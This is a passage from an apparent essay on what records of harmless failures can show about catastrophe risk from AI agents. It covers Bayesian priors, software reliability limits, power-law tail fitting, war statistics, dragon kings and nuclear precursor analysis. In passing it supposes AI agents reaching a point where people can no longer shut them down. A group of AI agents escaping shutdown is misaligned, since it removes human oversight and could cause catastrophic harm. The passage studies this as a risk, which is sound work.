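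*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) concludes from such conflicts that analysts should stop looking for a neutral prior and use one that reflects what they know. It also warns that using an upper limit to be safe can backfire in later calculations, and says "It is better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for a new drug in a familiar class, where doctors know a lot about similar drugs. With AI agents, people disagree about what knowledge is relevant, so a candid prior would mostly show what its author already believed, though that is still better than hiding the belief in a formula.

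Littlewood and Strigini show how much a conclusion about reliability can depend on prior belief. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and testers have seen it run for a thousand hours without a failure. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test began, an observer with this prior already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that chance by about four percentage points, to 50%.

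### Stating only part of a prior

Later work in software reliability uses conservative Bayesian inference to try to avoid assuming parts of a prior that nobody can defend. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let an assessor state only beliefs supported by evidence, then search all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst forecast.

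Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the lethality of a machine-speed failure is at most 1 in 10,000, but has no view about how high it is if it exceeds that. Before any evidence, the worst-case chance that the next 50 failures all stay bounded is about 90%. After 50 independent bounded failures, the worst-case chance for the next 50 is 97%.

The remaining 10% of doubt weakens the forecast most if it is assigned to a lethality of about 1.4%. That rate is low enough to give 50 bounded failures in a row a 48% chance, but high enough to give a 52% chance of a catastrophe in the next 50. A lethality of 100% would no longer affect the forecast, because the 50 survivals have refuted it.

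For the next 500 failures, the evidence raises the worst-case chance that all stay bounded only from 86% to 88%. Fifty survivals improve a forecast about the next fifty failures much more. If the analyst states no prior beliefs, the worst case is still that the next failure is certain to be a catastrophe, whatever is in the record.

The level of detail in the record matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. They find that if a log counts errors without separating the two kinds, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. Most lists of bounded failures are no more detailed than that log.

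### What engineers concluded about critical software

The problem became practical when aircraft makers began to trust software with flight controls. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and someone had to show that the software met that standard. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

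In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
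| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also be far too little data to estimate the rate well. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with the flat prior. Testers must see a billion hours without failure before they can put the chance of another billion at 50%. Littlewood and Strigini add that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the analyst starts with very strong beliefs, so switching methods doesn't remove the difficulty.

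Littlewood and Strigini found no way around this limit in other kinds of evidence either. A firm's good record with earlier programs helps only if the new one is similar, and nobody had a way to measure that similarity. If a method has succeeded in all n past uses, a flat prior on its success rate gives it an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time, which is 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. Combining such evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini thought these would still fall far short of the required levels.

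In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and thought its basic message still held, but they objected that people had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. A few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system, for example, are easier to assess than an air traffic network. The problem now also arises with self-driving cars, and *CUBICS* (2026) likewise says that it is impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes through mileage alone.

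None of this shows that critical software is dangerous. Aircraft software may have met its target all along, but testing could not have shown that it did. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that software failure doesn't have to be so improbable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did this by forbidding assessors to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor needed separate protection. The same advice suits a group of AI agents, and people can follow it without agreeing on the failure rate.

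### When exposure grows

So far we have assumed that every year carries the same exposure. If the use of AI agents grows, most of the exposure falls in recent years and very little in the early ones.

If exposure doubles every year, next year's exposure roughly equals all past exposure. For example, exposures of 1, 2 and 4 units in the first three years total 7, and the fourth year adds 8. After a record without a catastrophe, the rule of three limits the expected number of catastrophes to 3 over an amount of exposure equal to the past total. The limit for next year is therefore about 3, so even several years without a catastrophe rule out almost nothing about the next year.

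The table extends this to other growth rates, assuming steady growth for 16.6 years and a constant risk per unit of exposure.

| Yearly growth in exposure | Limit on expected catastrophes next year | Chance of at least one next year, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 100% | 3 | 50% |
| 900% | 27 | 90% |

A limit as high as 27 catastrophes in a year means only that the record no longer constrains the forecast, not that anyone should expect that many. The 90% figure comes almost entirely from the flat prior.

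Even these figures may overstate past exposure. If failures arise between agents, the number of pairs may matter more than the number of agents, and doubling the agents roughly quadruples the pairs. Next year's exposure would then be three times all past exposure, and the limit would be about 9.

The assumption of constant risk per unit may also overstate the risk, because people fix what breaks. If the risk per hour halves whenever exposure doubles, the yearly risk doesn't change and the first row of the table applies. Littlewood and Strigini give data on how fast one program improved as its developers removed faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each doubling of the running time therefore lengthened the time between failures by about 44%. If use doubled every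 year and safety improved at that pace, the number of failures would still grow by nearly 40% a year.

Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault might never appear in one copy of a program, but it would appear 20 times a year across 100,000 copies.

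An operator who controls how fast exposure grows can limit that growth to what the evidence supports, but nobody has such control over the total number of AI agents in the world. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping", for expanding a fleet of self-driving cars in stages. A few cars drive first, and their safe operation supports a forecast over a limited future period, which justifies a somewhat larger fleet. With a flat prior, a stage that adds 10% to all past exposure has a 91% chance of passing without a failure, while a stage that doubles it has a 50% chance, however long the trial has lasted.

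### Fewer trials than cases

Every calculation above also assumes that the trials are independent, which the 444 price spikes in American Airlines shares were not. If 50 bounded failures came in five episodes of ten, and all ten failures in an episode would have ended the same way, the limit on lethality is 45% instead of 5.8%. If the failures in an episode were only loosely linked, the limit is between those two figures.

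Risk may also be concentrated in a few years. Perhaps automated systems become dangerous only in a severe crisis, when many of them meet unfamiliar conditions at once. If the 16.6 years included two such crises, the record contains only two trials, and the next crisis could still have up to a 78% chance of causing a catastrophe. The calm years would be little evidence about that chance, however many glitches they contained.

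Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies of one program cut the wait to 114 years because each copy receives different inputs. But a faulty update or a particular date can trigger a fault in every copy at once, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. For such faults, running 10,000 copies provides no more evidence than running one.

Butler and Finelli worried about a related mistake, which is to treat a test without joint failures as evidence that programs fail independently. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose the teams made some of the same mistakes, and the true rate is once in 10 million hours. A test lasting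 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from such a test that the versions were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

Separate teams make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program received a million test inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is even less reason to assume that agents running on the same few AI models fail independently.

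*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can drop the assumption of independence and use a model that allows some dependence between one test and the next. The resulting claims are better justified but usually weaker. According to Salako and Muhammad, similar work has found that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

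### Do repeated false alarms show that something is safe?

The writer Scott Alexander has argued that people draw too much comfort from warnings that didn't come true. In his example, a doctor gives a patient increasing doses of an experimental drug and worries aloud before each one, but the patient is fine every time. Concluding that the drug is safe at every dose would be foolish, because a careful doctor starts worrying before the dangerous dose and so is bound to be wrong several times first. Alexander sees the same mistake when people mock those who worried about each larger generation of AI models.

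Uneventful years must also count for something, or no evidence could ever show that a fear was mistaken. A small example shows how both points can be true. Suppose there are ten dose levels, and the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that none of them is harmful and a 90% chance that harm begins at one of the ten, each equally likely.

| Doses taken without harm | Chance that no dose is harmful | Chance that the next dose is harmful |
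|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
| 9 | 53% | 47% |

Each safe dose makes it more likely that the drug is harmless at all ten levels. It also makes the next dose more likely to cause harm, because the threshold, if there is one, must be at one of the fewer remaining levels. A sceptic who cites the middle column and a doctor who cites the last one are both reading the evidence correctly.

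If the same dose were given ten times instead, and harm struck at random with a fixed probability, each safe dose would make the next one look safer, and the rule of three would apply. Uneventful years with similar trading programs resemble repeated doses. Giving agents larger budgets or control over machinery is closer to raising the dose, so Alexander's argument is the better guide in those cases.

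How much a failed warning should count also depends on what it claimed. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that nobody can mark a forecast as wrong before its deadline. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year forecasts of earthquakes in California. An earthquake that has not happened by 2026 may still happen by 2038. Scoring only the forecasts for earthquakes that have already occurred makes the forecasters seem to have underestimated the risk, while treating the other forecasts as false alarms would make them seem to have overestimated it.

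Lehmann's remedy is for forecasters to say how the risk is spread over time, so that others can check the part that has passed. Suppose that in 2010 someone gave a catastrophe a 50% chance by 2050, with the same risk every year. That forecast implies about a 75% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026. A forecast of "never" implies 100%, so a record without a catastrophe favours "never" by only 4 to 3. If the first forecast had instead been 50% by 2015, the record would favour "never" by 2 to 1. If someone made ten separate forecasts of that kind and none of the catastrophes happened, the record would favour "never" by about 1,000 to 1.

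## What a few dozen severities say about the largest ones

A count of failures puts an upper limit on how often catastrophes happen, but it doesn't include how large each failure was. A record with no catastrophes is more reassuring if failures become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage than if they become only three times rarer. To use the sizes as evidence, an analyst estimates the tail exponent α from the observed failures, then extends the curve to failures larger than any observed.

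### How to fit a tail

The usual method comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). Their exponent describes the density of events at each size, so it is one larger than α as defined earlier. The figures below are their exponents minus one.

Few things follow a power law at every size, so the analyst first needs a threshold, xmin, above which to fit one. A threshold that is too low includes small events that follow some other pattern, and one that is too high discards useful data. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the events above it and measures the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the data. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest gap.

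The analyst then chooses the α that makes the recorded severities most probable. For n events above the threshold, this maximum-likelihood estimate, also called the Hill estimator, is

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin), with a standard error of about α̂ / √n

Many researchers used to draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to it instead. Clauset and his co-authors tried both methods on 10,000 simulated severities with a true α of 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50. The straight line gave 0.39, or 0.19 when the histogram's bars widened with severity, and the error bars on these estimates did not reveal the error.

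Any data will produce some value of α, so the analyst also has to check that a power law is plausible. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted law, refits each one, and counts how many lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. If fewer than one in ten do, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise, the analyst compares its likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve.

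Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 events to estimate the power-law exponent, α. In their deliberately difficult test, finding the threshold where power-law behavior begins took about 1,000 events above it. With 100 events or fewer, samples from a lognormal or an exponential distribution typically passed as power laws. A few dozen flash crashes are therefore too few to reliably estimate α, find the threshold, or rule out those other distributions.

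### Thirty failures

Suppose 30 automated failures each cost their owners at least $10 million, and their losses give an estimated α of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√30, or 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 2.04.

| | α = 0.96 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failure costs over $200 million | 1 in 18 | 1 in 89 | 1 in 450 |
| Chance that it costs over $10 billion | 1 in 780 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
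| Average cost | infinite | $30 million | $20 million |

The chance of a failure 1,000 times the threshold varies by a factor of about 1,700 across the interval. Narrowing that to a factor of ten would require data on about 310 failures.

When α is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average, because rare giant losses add more to the total than common small ones do, and the average keeps growing as the record gets longer. The interval includes such values, so these failures may have no finite average cost. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the exact distribution of the estimate, and with it the interval runs from 1.01 to 2.08. This just excludes an infinite average, but an α of 1.01 would still put the average cost at about $1 billion. Taleb also shows that the estimate is too high on average by a factor of n/(n − 1), which makes the tail look lighter than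 it is, though only by about 3% in α with 30 events.

Even so, Taleb prefers estimating α to averaging the recorded losses, because a small record usually misses the largest ones. If the true α is 1.5, about 71% of 30-failure records contain no loss above $200 million. The largest loss in a typical record is about $100 million, but losses above that size account for roughly a third of the true average. Most analysts who averaged their own record would therefore get too low a figure, and they could not detect the error from the record alone.

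All of this assumes that the severities follow a power law. A lognormal centred on the threshold and fitted to the same kind of data puts the chance of a $10 billion loss at about 1 in 4 trillion, compared with 1 in 32,000 under the power law. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Yet 30 failures drawn from the power law would typically favour it over this lognormal by only about 9 to 1, which is too little to settle which curve is right. Clauset and his co-authors warn of this problem in using a fitted curve to predict events far beyond the data.

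### Price moves, money and deaths

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures severity. A share price cannot fall by more than 100%, so if the threshold is a fall of 1%, no event can exceed 100 times the threshold, and a fit to percentage falls can't be extended to events 1,000 times as large. Monetary losses have a much higher and vaguer limit. Deaths are limited by the number of people alive, and this is the only one of the three scales that extends to anything like a catastrophe.

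*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates an α of about 2.5 for economic losses from disasters and about 2.0 for deaths. Losses seem to have the lighter tail, but the intervals are too wide to be sure: 1.5 to 5.9 for losses and 1.1 to 5.9 for deaths. The interval for losses is that wide even though the fit used the 118 largest.

A light tail in dollar losses would not show that deaths also have a light tail. Drawing a conclusion about civilization from a fit to flash-crash losses involves switching from one scale of harm to another.

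### Two thousand years of war

The record of wars is far longer than that of automated failures, and it includes some enormous events. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths and found an α of about 0.67. When they rescaled every death toll to today's population, α was 0.63.

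Both values imply an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. Simply cutting the curve off at the world's population would leave them without the standard tools for heavy tails, which assume that severity has no upper limit. They stretched the scale instead. If L is the smallest death toll in the fit, H is the world's population (7.2 billion at the time) and Y is a war's death toll, the stretched value is

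Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

The formula barely changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 228 million after rescaling to today's population, and the formula raises the rescaled figure by less than 2%. It would raise the toll of a war that killed half of humanity from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, that of a war that killed 99% to about 33 billion, and that of a war that killed everyone to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to these stretched values, then converted the result back to real deaths.

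This gave a finite average, called the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, while the average of the recorded tolls is 17.7 million. The shadow mean is 2.9 times the recorded average when the threshold is 50,000 deaths, and 1.9 times when it is one million.

The correction is clever, but a rough calculation from the fitted values suggests that more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars deadlier, relative to world population, than any on record. The deadliest so far, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people then alive. The exact ceiling matters little, since raising H to 9 billion raises the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. It matters more whether the curve keeps its shape between 19% and 100% of humanity, as the correction assumes, because there are no data in that range.

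Cirillo and Taleb took more care over errors in the record. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Choosing each conflict's toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates hardly changed the exponent α. They also ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. It rose above 1 only when the deletions included very large conflicts such as the two world wars. They admit that many conflicts are missing from the record, particularly in the Americas before Europeans arrived, but think it unlikely that historians overlooked many with a million deaths or more.

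They treat survivorship much less thoroughly. Taleb writes in his book that the analysis ignored it, and that including it would increase the risk, since nobody would be alive to discuss a sufficiently violent past. He also writes that only since about 1960 could a single conflict kill everyone. Any earlier war would have left people to record it, so at most the last 55 of the 2,015 years need correcting. Even for those years, Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow suggests that survivors can use the ordinary likelihood. The claim that survivorship hides much of the danger of war therefore lacks support.

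It matters more that populations are less isolated than they were in ancient times. A war among the Romans could not reach Australia, so the size of each isolated population limited how many people a war could kill. Cirillo and Taleb point out that modern wars have no such barriers. Records from separate systems can likewise understate how severe a failure could be once those systems are connected, and operators of AI agents often want to connect them.

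### How long a quiet period has to last

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined a narrower set, the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted only battle deaths. Fifty-one wars exceeded the fitted threshold of 7,061 deaths. The estimated α for those wars was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07, and the power law easily passed the plausibility test.

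One study tested whether the world had become more peaceful after 1945. It counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which a quarter of the wars did. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. Many people see this lull as proof that something fundamental changed.

To test this, Clauset kept the historical starting date of each war and drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95. The odds of a large war never change in these simulated histories, so any lull in them is due to chance. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one, and about 11% contained a burst of violence comparable to the period from 1914 to 1939. According to his projections, the lull would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became good evidence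 of a lasting change.

He says the record doesn't rule out a real change, but any change cannot have been dramatic, and post-war efforts to prevent war have not yet shifted the statistics enough to show whether they work. He avoids the problem of the infinite average by not estimating an average. He forecasts only an event of a size that has already occurred, and gives a 43% chance per century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. This assumes that the underlying risk stays the same, as it seems to have done since 1823, which he finds mysterious given how much else has changed.

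Clauset could have roughly quadrupled his sample by including civil wars. He left them out because they have different causes and a different distribution of sizes. Someone studying flash crashes could similarly enlarge the sample by including the thousands of mini flash crashes, but has the same reason to leave them out.

The economist Michael Spagat believes that war has declined, but in a lecture he concedes Cirillo and Taleb's point that the decades after 1945 may have been a run of good luck. Taleb adds that, because of heavy tails, one huge war is enough to show that such wars happen, but only a very long quiet period can show that they have stopped. His rule, a form of the rule of three, is to wait three times the average gap between such wars. For conflicts with at least 10 million deaths, the average gap is about 133 years, so the wait would be about 400 years.

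The 2010 flash crash happened less than 17 years ago. If the lull since 1945 is too short to show that war has become milder, the period since 2010 without a disastrous automated failure is certainly too short to show that the severity distribution has a light tail.

### How growth produces a heavy tail

Taleb's book also explains why some kinds of failure may have heavy tails. He and Cirillo analyzed the 60 largest pandemics and found an α below 1, the lowest they had seen anywhere. It stayed below 1 when they used a random half of the data. Pandemics grow by multiplication, so their final sizes can follow a power law even if the total amount of exponential growth varies from case to case in a light-tailed way.

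The damage from a cascade of automated failures may keep doubling until people stop it. Suppose it doubles every minute, and people have a 50% chance of stopping it each minute. The chance that it grows a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, is roughly 1 in 1,000, and α is 1. If faster software makes the damage double every 30 seconds but people react no faster, the same growth takes five minutes, so its chance rises to about 1 in 32 and α falls to 0.5.

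In this simple model, α depends on how fast damage spreads compared with how fast people or safeguards stop it. An exponent estimated from today's trading programs would not apply to faster agents, however many crashes it was based on. Quicker automatic halts at exchanges would also change the exponent, for the better. Johnson and colleagues reported a change of this general kind in share prices, where the distribution of sizes differed for events shorter than about a second.

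### Dragon kings

Even with a heavier tail, a single curve covers failures of every size, so small failures are evidence about large ones. The physicist Didier Sornette thinks that some of the largest events do not belong on the curve. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he calls them dragon kings, meaning extreme events that come from a different mechanism and are larger than a power law fitted to the smaller events would predict. His six examples include city sizes, epileptic seizures, earthquakes and financial crashes.

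The rival idea is that there is nothing special about large events. *Prediction* (2010) illustrates it with an earthquake that begins like any small one and doesn't stop growing. If all earthquakes are like this, nobody can recognise a great one in advance, but we can still estimate from small ones how common great ones are. If some are dragon kings, we can't estimate their frequency this way, though the separate mechanism that produces them may give some warning.

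Financial crashes show why the unit of measurement matters. Sornette measures the drawdown, the total fall over a run of declining prices, because a run can be extraordinary even when no single day is. Suppose prices fall 10% on one day in 1,000. If days were independent, the chance of three such days in a row would be one in a billion. A crash like that suggests that sellers are reacting to one another. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) attributes crashes to this kind of feedback, driven by herding and borrowed money.

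A power law fitted to a few dozen failures can greatly underestimate the chance of the largest ones. Suppose 99% of failures follow a power law with an α of 2, and the other 1% run away and always reach 10,000 times the threshold. About 74% of 30-failure records would contain no runaway. A fit to one of those records would give an α near 2 and pass the usual tests, and an analyst would put the chance of a failure that large at 1 in 100 million, when the true chance is 1 in 100. If there is a point beyond which people could no longer shut down a group of AI agents, it would produce a tail of this kind.

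The evidence for dragon kings is mixed. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) developed a simple test for departures from a power law and applied it to natural disasters, financial crashes and jumps in electricity prices. It concluded that outliers do exist, but called it controversial to claim, as Sornette does, that they are more predictable. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, are enthusiastic about the evidence but admit that scarce data make the field delicate. *Mastering Uncertainty* lists successful warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before large falls in Chinese shares. These successes can't establish that the method works unless we also know how many other warnings were false alarms.

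*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like a dragon king among losses from attacks on financial computer systems. It divides attackers into thieves, who want money, and saboteurs, who want to do harm. Thieves mostly attack the edges of the system, where costs and profits suit them, and cause losses below some limit. Saboteurs attack the shared infrastructure everyone depends on, and when they succeed they cause a catastrophic loss, larger than any caused by a thief. If one attack in 1,000 is successful sabotage, the worst 0.1% of losses are all catastrophes, whatever the distribution of losses from theft.

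Most recorded attacks were committed by thieves, so a fit to that record mainly describes thieves rather than saboteurs. A larger sample of thefts would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to sabotage. But this conclusion follows from how the model divides attackers into the two groups, and the proof doesn't show how often saboteurs succeed, so that rate has to be estimated from other evidence.

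### When someone chose the failures because they were small

The standard estimate assumes that a failure of any size above the threshold would have entered the sample. This is false if the analyst collected only failures that turned out to be bounded. Suppose that ten failures had these severities, as multiples of the threshold:

1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 3.2, 4.5, 7 and 14

One analyst followed a set of systems from the start and recorded every failure above the threshold. Another searched for failures that ended below 20 times the threshold, and happened to find the same ten. The first can use the ordinary likelihood. The second needs a truncated likelihood, which divides the probability of each severity by the chance that a failure stays below 20. If c is the ceiling, the second analyst's estimate is the α that solves

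1/α − ln(c) / (c^α − 1) = the average of ln(xᵢ / xmin)

Without the second term on the left, this is the ordinary estimate again. The average logarithm of the ten severities is 0.985.

| | Every failure recorded | Only failures below 20 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated α | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 95% interval | 0.39 to 1.64 | below 0 to 1.54 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold, at the estimated α | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 170 |

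From the same ten numbers, the second analyst estimates a risk of an extreme failure more than six times as high as the first does. The absence of failures above 20 gives the first analyst information about α, because the chance that all ten would fall below 20 is only 31% if α is 0.74, compared with 61% if it is 1.01. The second analyst would have found no failures above 20 whatever the value of α, so their absence must not affect the estimate. The second interval even extends below zero, where a power law without a ceiling is impossible, so the sample puts practically no limit on how heavy the tail might be.

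Clauset and his co-authors mention that data with an upper cutoff need a different estimator. This is easy to miss because such data look the same as data without a cutoff. An analyst who used the ordinary estimator on a list of harmless glitches would get a tail that was too light, and the usual test of fit might well miss the error.

A count of the discarded cases would correct much of the error, as the number of lost aircraft did for Wald. If the second analyst learned that the search had left out one failure above 20, the estimate would be 10/(9.85 + 3.00), or 0.78, even if that failure's exact size remained unknown. If the search had left out none, the estimate would return to 1.01.

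Many lists of flash crashes include only events that pass a recovery test. This selection is harder to correct for than a ceiling on size, because the analyst would have to know how the chance of recovery changes with severity.

Someone who takes human survival as given would also use a truncated likelihood, with the ceiling at a catastrophe. This barely changes the exponent. In the example of 30 failures with an α of 1.5, a ceiling at 1,000 times the threshold lowers the estimate by less than 0.001, because so little of the distribution lies above it. The analyst's habit of collecting harmless cases can distort the fit much more than the anthropic shadow can. The exception is a dragon king that nobody survives, because a truncated likelihood doesn't constrain events above its ceiling.

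### Fits to cyber and AI failures

The nearest recent equivalent to a fit for AI failures comes from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) started from a published list of 24 cyber catastrophes in about 30 years, each with losses of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to fit, so they used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by event. This gave them more than 150 smaller events, which they call kittens, and four of the catastrophes, including the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

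Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, because each policy has a deductible and a limit. So Henderson and colleagues measured severity by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. The estimated α was 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, and the power law passed the plausibility test. The lognormal and a power law with a gradual cutoff fitted slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the plain power law because they wanted a worst case.

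They took the largest event in their data, the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, and estimated how often something larger would happen.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation across resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

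Valuing MOVEit at $2 billion, the paper concludes that a loss of $200 billion would happen about once in 206 years, and that insurers could cope with that. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, which is reason to hesitate before relying on it. The fit also does poorly in the paper's own comparison with history. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the fit predicts about one event at least ten times as costly since 1998, but nine have happened. The paper replies that most of the large losses came before 2005, and that the number of victims only loosely tracks cost. Both replies are reasonable, but the first implies that the risk has changed over time, and the second that the fit uses the wrong measure for a forecast in dollars.

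Henderson and colleagues also give reasons why the true tail may be lighter than their curve. Large data breaches seem to cost less per record than small ones. When the NotPetya attack spread in 2017, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers to protect themselves. The reassuring argument depends on a mechanism like this for limiting damage, but shutting down only works if people have time to do it.

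Work on AI systems is further from a usable fit. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of mistakes made by 21 language models. A plain power law was not the best fit for any of them, and for 17 the best-fitting curve fell more slowly than an exponential. But the grades have a fixed maximum and only eight levels above zero, and the paper says that such a scale can't support claims about the far tail. The scale also measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm follows when someone acts on it.

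*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) models the losses directly. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, it starts from data on older machines and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure with heavy-tailed losses. Experts can choose both ε and the weight of the tail until real incidents allow a better estimate. This approach makes the source of the numbers clear and allows for a dragon king. As of October 2026, however, there seems to be no sound fit to losses from interacting AI agents that could replace the experts' choices.

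## What near misses, models and experiments add

Analysts can measure the damage a failure did and also reconstruct how it happened, including how many safeguards failed and how many were still working when it stopped. Such reconstructions are the best reply to the doubts raised so far. Fifty harmless failures are fairly good evidence of safety if the first safeguard stopped all of them, but much weaker evidence if ten reached the last one.

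On 6 February 1996, a transformer shorted out in a storm and cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. A breaker then failed to close, so a backup generator could not supply one of the emergency circuits for nearly two and a half hours. Operators eventually closed the breaker, and the core was unharmed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance that this event would have damaged the core at 2 in 1,000.

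Engineers call such an event a precursor. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) defines a precursor as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one.

### How a regulator scores near misses

The NRC began its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By law, US plants must report safety failures and departures from their licence conditions. Reviewers discard about 85% of these reports as unimportant. For the rest, analysts enter the failures that happened into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million,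 and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. All 74 ended without core damage, so a list of outcomes would not show this difference.

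Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports the programme's early findings. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, after plants had started making changes in response to Three Mile Island, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000.

The 1980–1981 estimate shows how much the method can add. American reactors ran for around 140 reactor-years in 1980 and 1981 without a core-damage accident. By the rule of three, that record alone could rule out only rates above about 21 per 1,000 reactor-years, more than 100 times the precursor estimate. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years with no such accident. The 1969–1979 rate would have produced about ten accidents over that period, while the 1980–1981 rate gives a 49% chance of none.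 The 1980–1981 estimate is therefore consistent with the later record, although a much lower rate would also fit.

Few industries could copy this programme quickly. Inspectors work permanently at every plant, penalties for not reporting are severe, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. Analysts also need a model of the system good enough to show what would have happened next. The NRC had these advantages, but it changed its selection rules and models so often that Sattison thinks nobody should infer overall risk trends from its reports. There is no comparable reporting system for AI agents, and no comparable model of how a large group of them fails.

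### An example with three barriers

Suppose AI agents manage a regional power grid, and 20 times a year they start reacting to one another and make rapid, harmful changes. Three barriers protect the grid: fixed limits on what each agent can do, an automatic shutdown that disconnects the agents, and human operators who can disconnect them by hand. If all three fail, the region loses power for weeks.

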